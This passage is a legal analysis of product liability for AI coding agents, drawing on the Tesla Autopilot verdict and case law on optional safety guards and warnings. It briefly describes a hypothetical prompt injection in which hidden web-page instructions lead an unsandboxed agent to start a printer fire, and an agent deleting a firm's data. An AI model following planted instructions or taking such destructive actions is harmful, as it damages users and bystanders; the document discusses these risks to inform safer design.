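- Tesla's manual restricted Autosteer to highways and limited-access roads, but the software let drivers switch it on almost anywhere. General Motors already confined its Super Cruise system to suitable roads, and Tesla's own expert admitted that Tesla could have done the same.
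- The car checked attention by sensing force on the steering wheel. A driver with one hand on the wheel and his head below the dashboard could pass this check, whereas a camera might have caught him.
- The car detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it neither sounded an alarm nor braked. The two sides disagreed about whether McGee had disabled the automatic braking by pressing the accelerator.

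McGee's history with Autopilot also hurt Tesla's case. In three months of owning the car, he had 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot locked him out for inattention. He often got around the lockout by pulling over and shifting into Park, then back into Drive. On the final trip, he had already received one strikeout and was one warning chime away from another. Tesla's systems recorded all this, but the company did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

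### What the judge made of the label and the warnings

The plaintiffs' engineering expert, Alan Moore, wanted to testify that Tesla had exposed McGee to significant risk by letting him use beta software in a car. Judge Bloom excluded this opinion because Moore had not explained why beta software was more dangerous than a finished version or shown that the car industry agreed on what "beta" meant. Moore also wrote that beta agreements generally make testers accept whatever goes wrong, but he identified no evidence that Tesla had asked this of its drivers. A second expert, Mary Cummings, could still discuss the issue because Tesla had not challenged her opinion on it.

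The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla had not warned drivers clearly enough that Autopilot was a beta. They therefore used the word both as evidence of a dangerous design and as a warning that Tesla should have made more prominent. Judge Bloom's reasoning on the design argument would make it hard to prove a defect from a preview label alone. It doesn't help developers either, because a word without an agreed meaning can hardly show that a user accepted a particular risk.

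The messages on the Tesla's display told McGee to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. Judge Bloom classed them as instructions rather than warnings because they did not mention the danger of ignoring them. Under Florida law, a warning should state the serious consequences, such as injury or death. The owner's manual, which McGee had never read, stated them repeatedly, and Judge Bloom described its warnings as apparently "accurate, clear, and unambiguous".

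A person who has not read a warning normally cannot complain about its wording. Florida courts make an exception if the person did not read it because of how the manufacturer presented it. Tesla supplied the manual on the car's touchscreen, and Cummings testified that the warnings were hard to reach there. Judge Bloom left the question to the jury. Developers who put safety advice on a documentation page several clicks away from the button that starts the agent run a similar risk.

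Tesla also argued that it did not need to warn drivers about the danger of not watching the road because that danger was obvious. Judge Bloom thought the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to prevent a collision, and she was not convinced that this was obvious to an ordinary buyer of a product with that name. McGee accepted that he was in charge, but he had testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would help by keeping him in his lane and avoiding crashes.

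Two of the plaintiffs' four claims failed before trial. The manufacturing defect claim failed because the plaintiffs had no evidence of such a defect in McGee's car, and Judge Bloom rejected their suggestion that mistakes in AI software might count as one. The negligent misrepresentation claim failed because the injured person must have relied on the false statement, and neither Benavides Leon nor Angulo had relied on anything Tesla told its customers.

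The claims for defective design and failure to warn went to trial. Neither requires a bystander to have read or believed anything the manufacturer said. Florida courts regularly let bystanders sue over warnings that a manufacturer should have given the user. Florida also accepts a test under which a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and advertising helps form those expectations. Tesla's marketing could therefore support the two bystanders' case even if they had never seen it.

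### How the jury divided the fault

On 1 August 2025 the jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee 67 per cent. It put the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million and added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant and do not compensate anyone for a loss. Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* therefore refers to a $329 million verdict, while most other reports give Tesla's part of it:

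- Tesla's share of the losses: 33 per cent of $129 million = $42.6 million
- Punitive damages, against Tesla alone: $200 million
- Total for Tesla: $242.6 million, or about $243 million

Of the $42.6 million, $19.5 million was for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). McGee's 67 per cent share came to $86.4 million. Florida juries can assign fault to people who are not on trial. McGee was not a defendant, as Stempel noted in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (2025), and had settled with the plaintiffs separately.

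McGee's fault did not defeat the claim because comparative fault reduces a person's compensation only for that person's own carelessness, and the two people beside the Tahoe had not been careless. His share of the fault affected only how much of the damages Tesla had to pay. Tesla would have avoided liability if McGee had been the sole legal cause of the crash, as it argued he was. Judge Bloom replied that an injury can have several legal causes, and that the evidence allowed a jury to find that Autopilot's design had made drivers complacent.

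A driver who sued over his own injuries would be in a very different position. Suppose that a driver and a bystander each suffer a loss of $10 million in the same crash, and that the manufacturer's product is defective. The driver could recover these amounts from the manufacturer:

| Rule | Driver 67% at fault | Driver 50% at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Complete bar (contributory negligence) | $0 | $0 |
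| Pure comparative fault | $3.3 million | $5 million |
| Florida's present rule | $0 | $5 million |

Florida used pure comparative negligence until March 2023, when its legislature barred recovery by anyone more than 50 per cent at fault for their own harm. The change covers product liability as well as ordinary negligence. If McGee had been injured in the 2019 crash, he could have recovered a third of his losses, but a driver equally at fault in a crash today would get nothing.

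In Florida, each wrongdoer generally pays only its own share of the damages. If the driver was 67 per cent at fault, the bystander would recover $3.3 million of the $10 million from the manufacturer. The driver would owe the rest and might be unable to pay it. Some other states apply joint and several liability, which lets an injured person collect the full amount from either wrongdoer. California does this for economic losses such as medical bills, but not for pain and suffering.

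Under Florida's current rule, the same warning can therefore affect the two claims very differently. Suppose a clearer warning leads a jury to raise the driver's share of fault from 49 to 51 per cent. The driver's award falls from $5.1 million to nothing, while the bystander's award against the manufacturer falls only from $5.1 million to $4.9 million.

### Punitive damages and the appeal

Punitive damages made up 82 per cent of what the Miami verdict ordered Tesla to pay. Five months earlier, a Florida appeal court had refused to let Jeremy Banner's estate seek punitive damages in another case. Banner had switched on Autopilot about ten seconds before his Model 3 hit a lorry that was crossing the highway. The car passed under the trailer, killing him instantly. His estate argued that Tesla knew from earlier crashes that Autopilot could not handle cross-traffic.

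Kuntz, writing for three judges, held that punitive damages in Florida require negligence as serious as that needed for a manslaughter conviction. The court found no evidence that Tesla knew, or should have known, that its features were likely to kill or badly injure people. It described Autopilot as state of the art and noted that Tesla had repeatedly warned drivers against misuse. Warnings can therefore protect a company from punitive damages even where they would not protect it from an ordinary claim. The *Banner* ruling did not affect ordinary claims.

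Judge Bloom reached the opposite result on what she regarded as a fuller record. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal body that investigates crashes, had recommended in 2017 that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for, and Tesla did not respond. General Motors had imposed this limit, and there was evidence that Tesla could have done the same. She thought a jury could find from this record that Tesla had shown reckless disregard for human life.

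Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial, Electrek reported. Afterwards it asked for a new trial or a lower award, and complained that references to statements by its chief executive, Elon Musk, had misled the jury. Judge Bloom refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026).

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and no ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

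Business groups and state officials have filed briefs supporting Tesla. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the Chamber and three other groups argue that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. They add that braking for objects outside the lane would have caused false alarms and perhaps rear-end collisions. They believe the verdict punishes Tesla for offering one safety technology without several more, and will discourage manufacturers from offering any.

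This argument is strongest on automatic braking, where the plaintiffs' experts could not explain exactly how the system should have worked. It is weaker on the restriction to suitable roads, which another manufacturer had already introduced. The Chamber also writes that McGee "overrode every safety feature", but the parties agreed that Autopilot was still engaged to some degree and disputed whether emergency braking was.

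The size of the punitive award may be easier to challenge. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to cut it to three times the compensatory damages if it does not overturn the verdict, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Three times Tesla's share of those damages would be $127.7 million, which would reduce its total bill to about $170 million. If the court instead multiplied the full $129 million in compensatory damages, the limit would be $387 million and the punitive award would stand. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) opposes any punitive damages because the jury assigned most of the blame to the driver.

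### What drivers infer from the name

Tesla's marketing conflicted with its written warnings. In one video, Tesla stated that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Tesla had staged parts of the video, and one of its cars crashed during filming. In 2016 Musk claimed that cars on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers. Two days before the Key Largo crash, he predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe. There was no evidence that McGee had seen the video or heard these statements, and he did not think Musk had influenced his purchase. He recalled watching videos of Tesla drivers with their hands off the wheel.

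Every buyer saw the name "Autopilot". The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, tested the name's effect in a survey of about 2,000 drivers, published in 2019. The IIHS gave drivers the names of Level 2 systems, five in all, without naming the carmakers. Of those asked about "Autopilot", 48 per cent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33 per cent or fewer for each of the other names. Six per cent thought it would be safe to take a nap, compared with 3 per cent for the others.

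The survey measured the public's impressions of the names, not how owners behave after reading Tesla's notices. In 2022 the IIHS published a separate survey of about 600 regular users of driver-assistance systems. It found that 42 per cent of Autopilot users were comfortable treating their car as self-driving, compared with 12 per cent of users of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Many Autopilot users evidently still made this mistake despite experience and repeated warnings. But the figure was highest, at 53 per cent, for General Motors' Super Cruise, whose name suggests less automation. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, so a system's design probably affects trust at least as much as its name.

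Tesla's own survey in Germany produced a much lower figure, with 47 of 675 drivers, or 7 per cent, believing that the car could drive itself. Judge Bloom still thought the number significant. Even a small percentage matters for a product that can kill strangers, because at that rate a manufacturer with a million customers would have 70,000 who misunderstood it.

Regulators have also criticised the name. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, concluded that "Autopilot" was misleading because it suggests that drivers are not in control, and noted that other carmakers generally prefer words such as "assist". In July 2022 California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of false advertising over the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Tesla's advertisements told buyers that the features required active supervision,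 but the department argued that a misleading name is still misleading when a disclaimer contradicts it. In December 2025 the department ruled against Tesla and proposed to suspend its licence to sell cars in the state for 30 days. Tesla avoided the suspension in February 2026, after it stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing.

Misleading marketing may give injured drivers a stronger claim than bystanders, because drivers can say they relied on it. In February 2023 a Model S on Autopilot hit a fire engine blocking a Californian motorway, killing the driver, Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, and badly injuring his brother. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) that a federal judge allowed a fraud claim over the name "Autopilot" and Musk's statements to proceed. Tesla settled confidentially in September 2026, before a jury could hear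 the case.

Buyers who never crashed can still sue over what they paid. According to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*, Tesla argues that a class action by buyers should not continue because nothing proves that they all saw the disputed statement on its website.

An earlier case over Siri, Apple's voice assistant, shows how hard such claims can be. Apple launched Siri as a disclosed beta on the iPhone 4S in 2011, but its television advertisements showed Siri answering questions with ease. Buyers sued in *In re iPhone 4S Consumer Litigation*, complaining that Siri often failed to understand them or gave wrong answers. A federal court in California dismissed the case in 2014, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal. The main difficulty was that the buyers had not identified a specific enough promise that Siri had broken. The beta disclosure fitted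 Apple's argument that nobody had promised perfection, but the case did not establish that a beta label excuses misleading advertisements. It also concerned disappointed buyers rather than injured people.

### How far the comparison with software agents holds

An agent's developer can be in much the same position as Tesla. It may advertise an agent that finishes work on its own while telling users in its terms to check every step. It may have logs showing that a user approves hundreds of commands without reading them, as Tesla had records of McGee's strikeouts. If the developer tells users to keep a preview away from live systems, a plaintiff can ask why the software connects to them anyway. Judge Bloom allowed a very similar argument about Autopilot and unsuitable roads.

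The comparison is weaker on the user's share of the fault. McGee had a view of at least 1,000 feet, which gave him about 11 seconds at 62 mph, and he needed only to look up and brake. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, had no comparable chance to stop a single delete command that took effect at once. Drivers also hold licences and must obey traffic laws, so a jury can easily identify what McGee did wrong. No similar rules set out how closely an ordinary user must watch an agent. A jury might therefore assign a user less than McGee's 67 per cent of the fault, unless the user had ignored a simple precaution.

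People harmed by agents would also lack some of the evidence that helped the plaintiffs in Miami. The NTSB and NHTSA had investigated Tesla's crashes for years, and their findings helped show what Tesla knew. Someone suing over an agent would depend much more on the developer's own records. The developer of a remotely hosted agent might also dispute that it sells a product, which a carmaker cannot do.

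The largest difference is the kind of harm. Most of the $129 million compensated for a death and lasting injuries. If an agent deleted a stranger's files, the stranger might have the same kind of evidence of careless design and exaggerated advertising, but the economic loss rule could end the claim before a jury heard it.

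## Advice to use a sandbox and the law on optional safety equipment

Tesla let drivers use Autosteer on roads it was not designed for, and Judge Bloom allowed a jury to treat that as a design defect. Developers of AI agents face a similar question when they advise users to run an agent in a sandbox but leave them to set one up. If the agent then does damage that a sandbox would have prevented, the developer will argue that the user ignored its advice. Makers of punch presses, school buses and meat grinders have made much the same argument in US courts for decades. It is strongest when the user was an expert who knew about the safeguard and had a reason to do without it, and much weaker when an ordinary user never turned on a protection that the developer could have turned on for everyone.

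### Which protections are on by default

A sandbox limits which files a coding agent can change and which servers it can contact. Anthropic says an agent needs both limits because an attacker who took control of it could use open network access to send out the user's private keys, or could alter system files to regain blocked network access.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, includes a sandbox for the commands it runs. According to Anthropic, users turn it on from a settings panel, and it does not run directly on Windows. Anthropic tells Linux users to install two more packages. The sandbox does not cover some of Claude Code's other tools or its connections to outside services, so Anthropic advises users who want a single boundary around everything to run the whole program in a container or similar enclosure. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs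 the commands anyway. A company can change that default and make the sandbox compulsory for its staff. Users who leave the sandbox off rely mainly on permission prompts, in which Claude Code asks for approval before it acts.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, starts with more protection. By default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex has no network access, can typically change only the files in the current project, and needs approval to go beyond these limits. Users can switch to full access. Codex originally had no sandbox on Windows. Wiesen recalls in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that in September 2025 Windows users had to choose between approving nearly every command and letting Codex run everything unchecked.

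A sandbox is therefore standard in Codex and optional in Claude Code, a direct competitor, which would interest a court.

### A guard left to the buyer

*Bexiga v. Havir Manufacturing Corp* (1972), decided by the Supreme Court of New Jersey, concerned a ten-ton punch press that Havir had sold without any device to protect the operator's hands. In June 1966 John Bexiga, an 18-year-old school student who worked nights at a factory, used the press for the first time. He placed a metal disc under the ram by hand and pressed a pedal to bring the ram down, repeating this about 270 times in 40 minutes. Then he reached in to straighten a disc as his foot went to the pedal, and the ram crushed his hand.

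Havir had followed the trade custom of leaving safety devices to the buyer. A New Jersey statute also required factory owners to guard their presses. Bexiga's expert testified that buyers "almost never" did so. He described two remedies, a gate and a pair of buttons. The gate could keep hands away from the ram, but its shape would depend on the job. The buttons, set far enough apart to occupy both hands, would suit every normal job, and manufacturers already fitted them to larger presses.

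The court agreed that Havir could not be expected to supply a gate for every task, but held that a jury could find the press defective because it lacked the two buttons. A manufacturer that can feasibly install a necessary safety device may not leave its installation to what the court called "the haphazard conduct of the ultimate purchaser". The court sent the case back for a new trial.

Confining the agent to the project's own folder resembles the buttons, because nearly every coding task can begin that way and a developer can build in the limit for everyone. A list of approved servers is more like the gate, because it depends on the project and a developer cannot write it in advance. Havir's lawyers had suggested that a safety device might get in the way when the press was punching holes in long pipes. The court replied that no evidence showed that an operator could not switch the buttons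 off for such a job. A sandbox that is on by default but that users can switch off answers the same objection.

The court also refused to let Havir argue that Bexiga had been careless, because the missing device should have kept his hand out from under the ram. In *Suter v. San Angelo Foundry & Machine Company* (1979), a jury divided the fault equally between a worker and the maker of a machine, and the trial judge halved the worker's $25,000 in damages. The New Jersey courts gave him the full sum, reasoning that an employee doing an assigned task on a factory machine has no real choice about the risk. An employee whose manager requires an agent to run unattended could make the same argument, but a freelance programmer who chose to work that way could not.

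Few states still go as far as New Jersey. FBT Gibbons' *When Buyers Choose and Manufacturers Pay*, a law firm's April 2026 survey for defence lawyers, lists only Minnesota and Alabama as other examples. Many other states, including Texas and Michigan, weigh the risks of a design against its usefulness case by case. New York, Missouri, Indiana and Iowa give manufacturers more protection when an informed buyer has declined an optional safety feature.

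### When an informed buyer may choose

*Scarangella v. Thomas Built* (1999), decided by the New York Court of Appeals, concerned a reversing school bus that badly injured Concetta Scarangella, a driver, in her employer's parking yard. The manufacturer, Thomas Built Buses, offered an alarm that sounded whenever a driver selected reverse. Kevin Clifford, who ran the bus company and had worked there for over 30 years, knew about the alarm but decided against it because the yard was in a residential area, the neighbours were already complaining about noise, and the alarm "screams". He told his drivers to sound the ordinary horn instead.

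The court held that the missing alarm was not a design defect. Under its test, a manufacturer is not liable for leaving out an optional safety feature if three conditions hold:

- The buyer is thoroughly knowledgeable about the product and its use, and actually knows that the feature is available.
- There are normal circumstances of use in which the product is not unreasonably dangerous without the feature.
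- The buyer is in a position to weigh the benefits and risks of doing without it in the buyer's own planned use.

The reasoning is that such a buyer can judge the risk better than the manufacturer. Wilson Elser's *Optional Safety Features Let the Sophisticated Purchaser Decide* (2014) adds that a feature which protects people in one setting can endanger them in another. The manufacturer can win even if the buyer's substitute for the feature doesn't work. Scarangella lost although she testified that she had heard no horn.

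Later cases show that the defence can easily fail. In the New York Court of Appeals' *Passante v Agway Consumer Prods., Inc* (2009), a warehouse worker fell from a ramp between a loading dock and a lorry when the lorry moved off. His employer had declined a device that would have locked the lorry in place. The employer knew the equipment well, but the manufacturer had described the gap as a "Danger Zone" in its brochure for the device and warned that lorries moved even with their brakes on. The court concluded that the sellers had not shown that the ramp was reasonably safe in normal use without the device, and let the claim proceed. A dissenting judge objected that the cheapest version of the device would have added more than 50 per cent to the ramp's price, and that the employer had sensible reasons for refusing it.

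A seller's defence can also be weaker if the buyer did not know the safety equipment was available. New York Appellate Digest's *The Defective-Design Cause of Action Against the Sellers of a Truck* summarises a 2021 decision that revived a claim over a missing reversing alarm because the buyer testified that he had not known he could order one.

The buyer who declines optional safety equipment need not be the person who uses the product. In the New York Court of Appeals' *Fasolas v Bobcat of New York, Inc* (2019), a man rented a small loader, and a tree came through its open cab and killed him. The rental company had paid about $22,000 for the loader and had not bought an optional door kit that cost $800 to $1,000. A jury awarded $1 million. The court ordered a new trial of the design claim against the manufacturer and distributor, because a rental company that questions its customers and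 controls who gets which machine may be able to weigh the risk. Anthropic could use this argument if a company built an agent on Anthropic's model and chose to leave out a sandbox. The company would be the informed buyer, and its customers might have no design claim against Anthropic over the missing sandbox.

### Three users and a fire

Suppose that an agent running without a sandbox reads a web page containing hidden instructions and follows them, sending a command to a 3D printer on the same network. The printer overheats and starts a fire that does $100,000 of damage to the building. A limit on network access would have stopped the command. Because the fire damaged other property, the economic loss rule does not block a claim for the damage, as it might for deleted data. Suppose also that a New York court treats the agent as a product.

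A professional software developer has used sandboxes for years and turned this one off so that the agent could send test jobs to the printer. She knows agents well and knows that the sandbox is available. The agent is reasonably safe without it in some normal uses, such as work on a spare computer with no stored passwords and no access to dangerous equipment. She also knows what is on her network and can weigh the risk better than the company that built the agent. The exception should therefore defeat her claim that the sandbox ought to have been standard.

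The owner of a small design firm uses the same agent to update the firm's website. He skimmed the installation guide and never turned the sandbox on. He knows his own business but probably does not know how instructions on a stranger's web page can redirect an agent. A link in the guide may not prove that he actually knew about the sandbox. Small firms normally run agents on office computers that hold customer records and share a network with other equipment, so the agent looks more like the ramp in *Passante* than the bus in *Scarangella*. He cannot weigh the danger of an attack he has never heard of. The exception probably does not apply, so a jury would decide whether the design was defective. If it found a defect but put 60 per cent of the fault on him, he would recover $40,000. The result could change if an IT consultant had considered the sandbox and advised against it.

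The exception most clearly fails for a consumer who asks the agent to tidy a folder of holiday photographs. He lacks thorough knowledge of the product and cannot assess the risk, and either is enough to defeat the exception. The developer must then defend its default on the merits, though it can still point to its warnings and argue that he was careless.

All three results depend on the user having made a decision. Clifford had to choose whether to buy the alarm, whereas a free sandbox that is off by default can stay off without anyone thinking about it. The New York test protects "a well-considered decision by the buyer", and a user who never opened the sandbox setting is unlikely to have made one. A developer that wants this defence would do better to make users choose during installation and record their reasons.

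The rule can also affect people who had no say in whether to use a sandbox. A disclaimer would not bind a landlord who owned the burnt building, but the software developer's informed decision to go without a sandbox could defeat the landlord's design claim too, because it means that the product was not defective. The landlord would have to sue the developer instead. Total strangers have a stronger argument against applying the rule. In *Passante*, the court explained that the buses in *Scarangella* reversed only in the yard, where there were no schoolchildren or outside pedestrians. An agent with open internet access can reach almost anyone, which makes it harder to show that normal use is reasonably safe without a sandbox.

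### Safeguards that users remove

Many agents start with protections that users later turn off. In September 1993 Luis Liriano, a 17-year-old supermarket worker, lost his hand and lower forearm in a meat grinder. Hobart had sold the grinder with a guard, which the supermarket had removed. Hobart made the grinder in 1961 and put no warning on it about using it without the guard. In 1962, after learning that buyers were removing the guards, Hobart began putting such warnings on new grinders.

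The Second Circuit summarized the earlier New York cases in *Liriano v. Hobart Corporation* (1998). In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut holes in a machine's safety shield. The state's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for the design after such a substantial alteration, even if the alteration was foreseeable. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), a forklift's guard came off easily and the forklift was more useful without it. The same court held that a manufacturer could be liable if it had purposely built the product to work without its guard.

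A documented setting that removes an agent's limits looks much more like the forklift's guard than the broken shield, because the developer designed the agent to run without those limits and explained how. If a user rewrote the program to defeat a limit that had no off switch, the case would be closer to *Robinson*, and the developer would have a strong defence on design.

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, asked the state's highest court whether a manufacturer could still be liable for failing to warn about a guard that someone else had removed. The state court answered later in 1998 that it could, and New York courts have continued to apply that rule. In 1999 the Second Circuit upheld the verdict against Hobart. It reasoned that the danger of a meat grinder might be obvious, but a worker might not know that guards existed and that he should use the machine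 only with one. The court compared a warning about the guard to a road sign for a flatter route, which gives drivers a safer choice even if they can already see that the hill ahead is steep.

The jury assigned 5 per cent of the blame to Hobart and 95 per cent to the supermarket. A second jury later held Liriano one-third responsible. If the first split applied to the remaining two-thirds, Hobart's share was about 3 per cent of the total.

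Bowbeer and Killoran's paper *Liriano v. Hobart Corp* (1999) criticized that year's ruling in the case. Bowbeer was a lawyer at the manufacturer 3M, and Killoran was a partner in a law firm. They objected that the court had let the jury assume a warning would have prevented the accident, although Liriano could not read English. They also argued that manufacturers would respond by covering their products in warnings, so people would pay less attention to the important ones. And they thought it unreasonable to expect Hobart to trace the owners of grinders it had sold decades earlier.

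The cost of tracing owners is hardly a problem for an agent's developer, which can show every user a new warning with the next update. The objection about too many warnings applies fully to agents. A short message at the switch that turns the sandbox off would probably do more good than another page of documentation. An engineer in *Passante* made the same point about the ramp when he proposed putting a warning on the chain that operated it, because the existing warning was on a wall.

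*Liriano* concerned only warnings, but a safeguard that users keep removing can also count as a bad design. Past Paper Hero's *Cepeda v. Cumberland Eng'g Co* summarises a 1978 New Jersey case about a machine with a guard that workers often had to remove. The court held that a manufacturer may have to foresee that someone will run such a machine unguarded, and that a practical remedy might be an interlock, which stops the machine unless the guard is in place. If users give up on an agent's sandbox because it blocks too many routine tasks, the developer could add an equivalent check that prevents the agent from running unattended unless it detects a container.

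### Whether a warning can replace a safer design

In 1965 the American Law Institute published section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the text on which many states built strict product liability. Comment j, one of its explanatory notes, lets a seller that gives a warning "reasonably assume that it will be read and heeded". Under this comment, a product with a warning is not defective if it is safe when the user follows the warning. This would give an almost complete defence to a developer that warns users to run its agent in a sandbox, if the agent is safe there.

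The Restatement (Third) of 1998 rejected that approach. Under comment l to section 2, a developer that can reasonably design a risk out of a product must do so rather than give a warning that leaves a significant part of the risk in place. Warnings may not reach users, and users may be inattentive or have little motivation to follow them. But if no safer design is reasonable, an adequate warning will normally be enough.

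The Texas Supreme Court's *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998) shows how much the choice between the two comments can matter. Roberto Martinez was fitting a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch wheel when it exploded. A prominent label on the tyre warned against this mismatch and showed a worker thrown into the air. Martinez leaned over the tyre while inflating it and used none of the equipment that the label called for. He said he thought the sizes matched because he had just taken a 16-inch tyre off the same wheel. His employer had not given him a working tyre-mounting machine.

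Martinez argued that a stronger wire in the tyre's edge would have prevented the explosion. He did not complain about the warning. Three competitors had adopted the stronger wire by 1982, and Goodrich did so in 1991, a year after making this tyre. Goodrich relied on comment j, but the court refused to follow it and upheld the jury's finding that the tyre was defective. The jury had assigned none of the blame to Martinez. The court upheld compensation of $5.5 million, less $1.4 million from a settlement with two other companies.

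The court treated the warning as one factor for the jury to weigh, and acknowledged that the small number of accidents after tyres began carrying this label might have persuaded many juries. The dissenting judges would have held that a warning this clear made the tyre reasonably safe as a matter of law. Under the majority's view, advice to use a sandbox strengthens a developer's case before a jury but rarely allows the developer to avoid a jury trial.

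### How often people heed warnings

Later research gives little support to comment j's claim about behaviour where the advice is in contract terms. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in a thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those spent too little time on it to have read much. A developer that mentions a sandbox only in its terms can expect almost no one to see the advice.

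Warnings that interrupt people work better. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt studied how Chrome and Firefox users responded to more than 25 million security warnings. Users clicked through less than 10 per cent of Firefox's warnings about malicious software and about 23 per cent of Chrome's. For warnings that a website's security certificate was faulty, which are often false alarms, the figures were 33 per cent for Firefox and 70 per cent for Chrome. Akhawe and Felt concluded that browser warnings can be effective and that their design makes a large difference.

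People who use agents see warnings far more often than people who browse the web. Anthropic names "approval fatigue" as a weakness of permission prompts, and it reported in 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93 per cent of them. Most of the requests may have been harmless, so this rate does not prove that users approved them without reading. But someone who approves almost every request may easily miss a harmful one.

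Users seem less inclined to check each step as they gain experience. In a study published in February 2026, Anthropic found that new Claude Code users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in over 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent, so they were still watching its work. Some may have been working inside a sandbox, where running unattended is much safer. Within OpenAI, an automatic reviewer now replaces most human approvals.

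These figures fit comment l much better than comment j. Even effective warnings leave a substantial minority of people unprotected, and a default also protects people who read nothing. But the same evidence can help a developer defend against a claim for failure to warn. If hardly anyone reads a warning on a documentation page, its absence probably did not cause the accident. The Second Circuit avoided this problem in *Liriano* by requiring Hobart to show that a warning would have made no difference. The claim may be harder to win in courts that leave the burden of proof with the injured person.

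### The advice as evidence against the developer

A developer's advice to use a sandbox can help an injured person prove that the risk was foreseeable and that a reasonable alternative design existed. Anthropic says its sandbox can stop an agent that has taken in hidden instructions from altering sensitive system files or leaking information, and that turning it on reduces prompts and increases safety. A lawyer for the small design firm could read that explanation to a jury, much as the court in *Passante* used the brochure against the company that sold the ramp.

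The magazine *In Compliance*, written for product engineers, warns manufacturers that injured people will treat the sale of a safer version, by the same company or another, as proof that the safer design was feasible. A claimant could use Codex's default in this way against the developer of a coding agent that leaves its sandbox off. A claimant could also point to a developer's own decision to offer a sandbox on one operating system but not another, although the technical difficulties may differ between the two.

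A developer would gain little by deleting the advice to use a sandbox. It would lose its best evidence that the user was careless and would invite a claim for failure to warn. Its engineers' messages and test results could still show what it knew. In *Martinez*, the evidence included a record of a 1976 test in which one of the companies that later formed Goodrich made a 16-inch tyre explode on a larger wheel.

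### The case for leaving the choice to users

The developer's best reply is that expert users need flexible tools and that no default suits every task. A programmer may need the agent to download packages, use a company's internal servers or release software to live systems, and a strict sandbox blocks all of these until someone adjusts it. Ausness, a law professor, writes that personal autonomy and consumer choice sometimes prevail over safety in product liability law. The Restatement also lets a jury consider how an alternative design would affect the range of products that people can buy.

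Iowa's version of the optional equipment rule closely matches this reply. According to FBT Gibbons, it protects a manufacturer only if the product has several uses and the safety feature would impair some of them. A coding agent has many uses. Network limits impair some of them, but a limit on changing files outside the project impairs far fewer.

The argument supports letting users turn a sandbox off much better than it supports leaving the sandbox off by default. Codex starts with its limits on and lets experts remove them, so users can have a protective default without losing flexibility. Anthropic could answer that Claude Code also has a protective default, because it asks permission before it acts, and that a sandbox they had not configured would confuse some users. A jury might accept permission prompts as a reasonable alternative, but Anthropic's own account of approval fatigue would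 make this harder to argue.

A developer can also deny that a sandbox would have prevented the loss. A sandbox that blocked Railway's servers would have stopped the deletion at PocketOS, but the firm might well have allowed access to them so that the agent could do its work. The agent could then have deleted the same data from inside the sandbox, unless another limit kept it from reading the token.

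## Chatbot disclaimers and terms of use in court

Developers advise agent users to set up a sandbox. They advise chatbot users to check the answers, usually in a line such as "AI can make mistakes". Judges in the United States, Germany and Canada have ruled on wrong answers that someone could have checked. Only the American judge counted the opportunity to check in the company's favor.

### A warning that helped OpenAI

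Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun rights group. ChatGPT wrongly replied that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, found the answer suspicious and knew within 90 minutes that it was false. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason of the Gwinnett County Superior Court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

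Judge Cason used OpenAI's warnings in two ways. One was to decide how a reader would understand ChatGPT's answer. In Georgia, a statement is defamatory only if a reader could reasonably take it to describe "actual facts" about the claimant, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025). Judge Cason reasoned that a reader in Riehl's position knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes invents things, had seen repeated warnings about this, and was using a version whose data ended before the lawsuit began. A reasonable reader in that position would not have believed the answer without trying to verify it, so the answer did not defame Walters.

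Usage warnings rarely help defeat a claim by someone who neither saw them nor accepted any terms, but OpenAI's warnings to Riehl helped defeat such a claim by Walters. A false accusation damages someone's reputation only if a reader believes it, and a warning can stop the reader from believing it. By contrast, a warning to a driver doesn't reduce the injuries of a pedestrian hit by the car.

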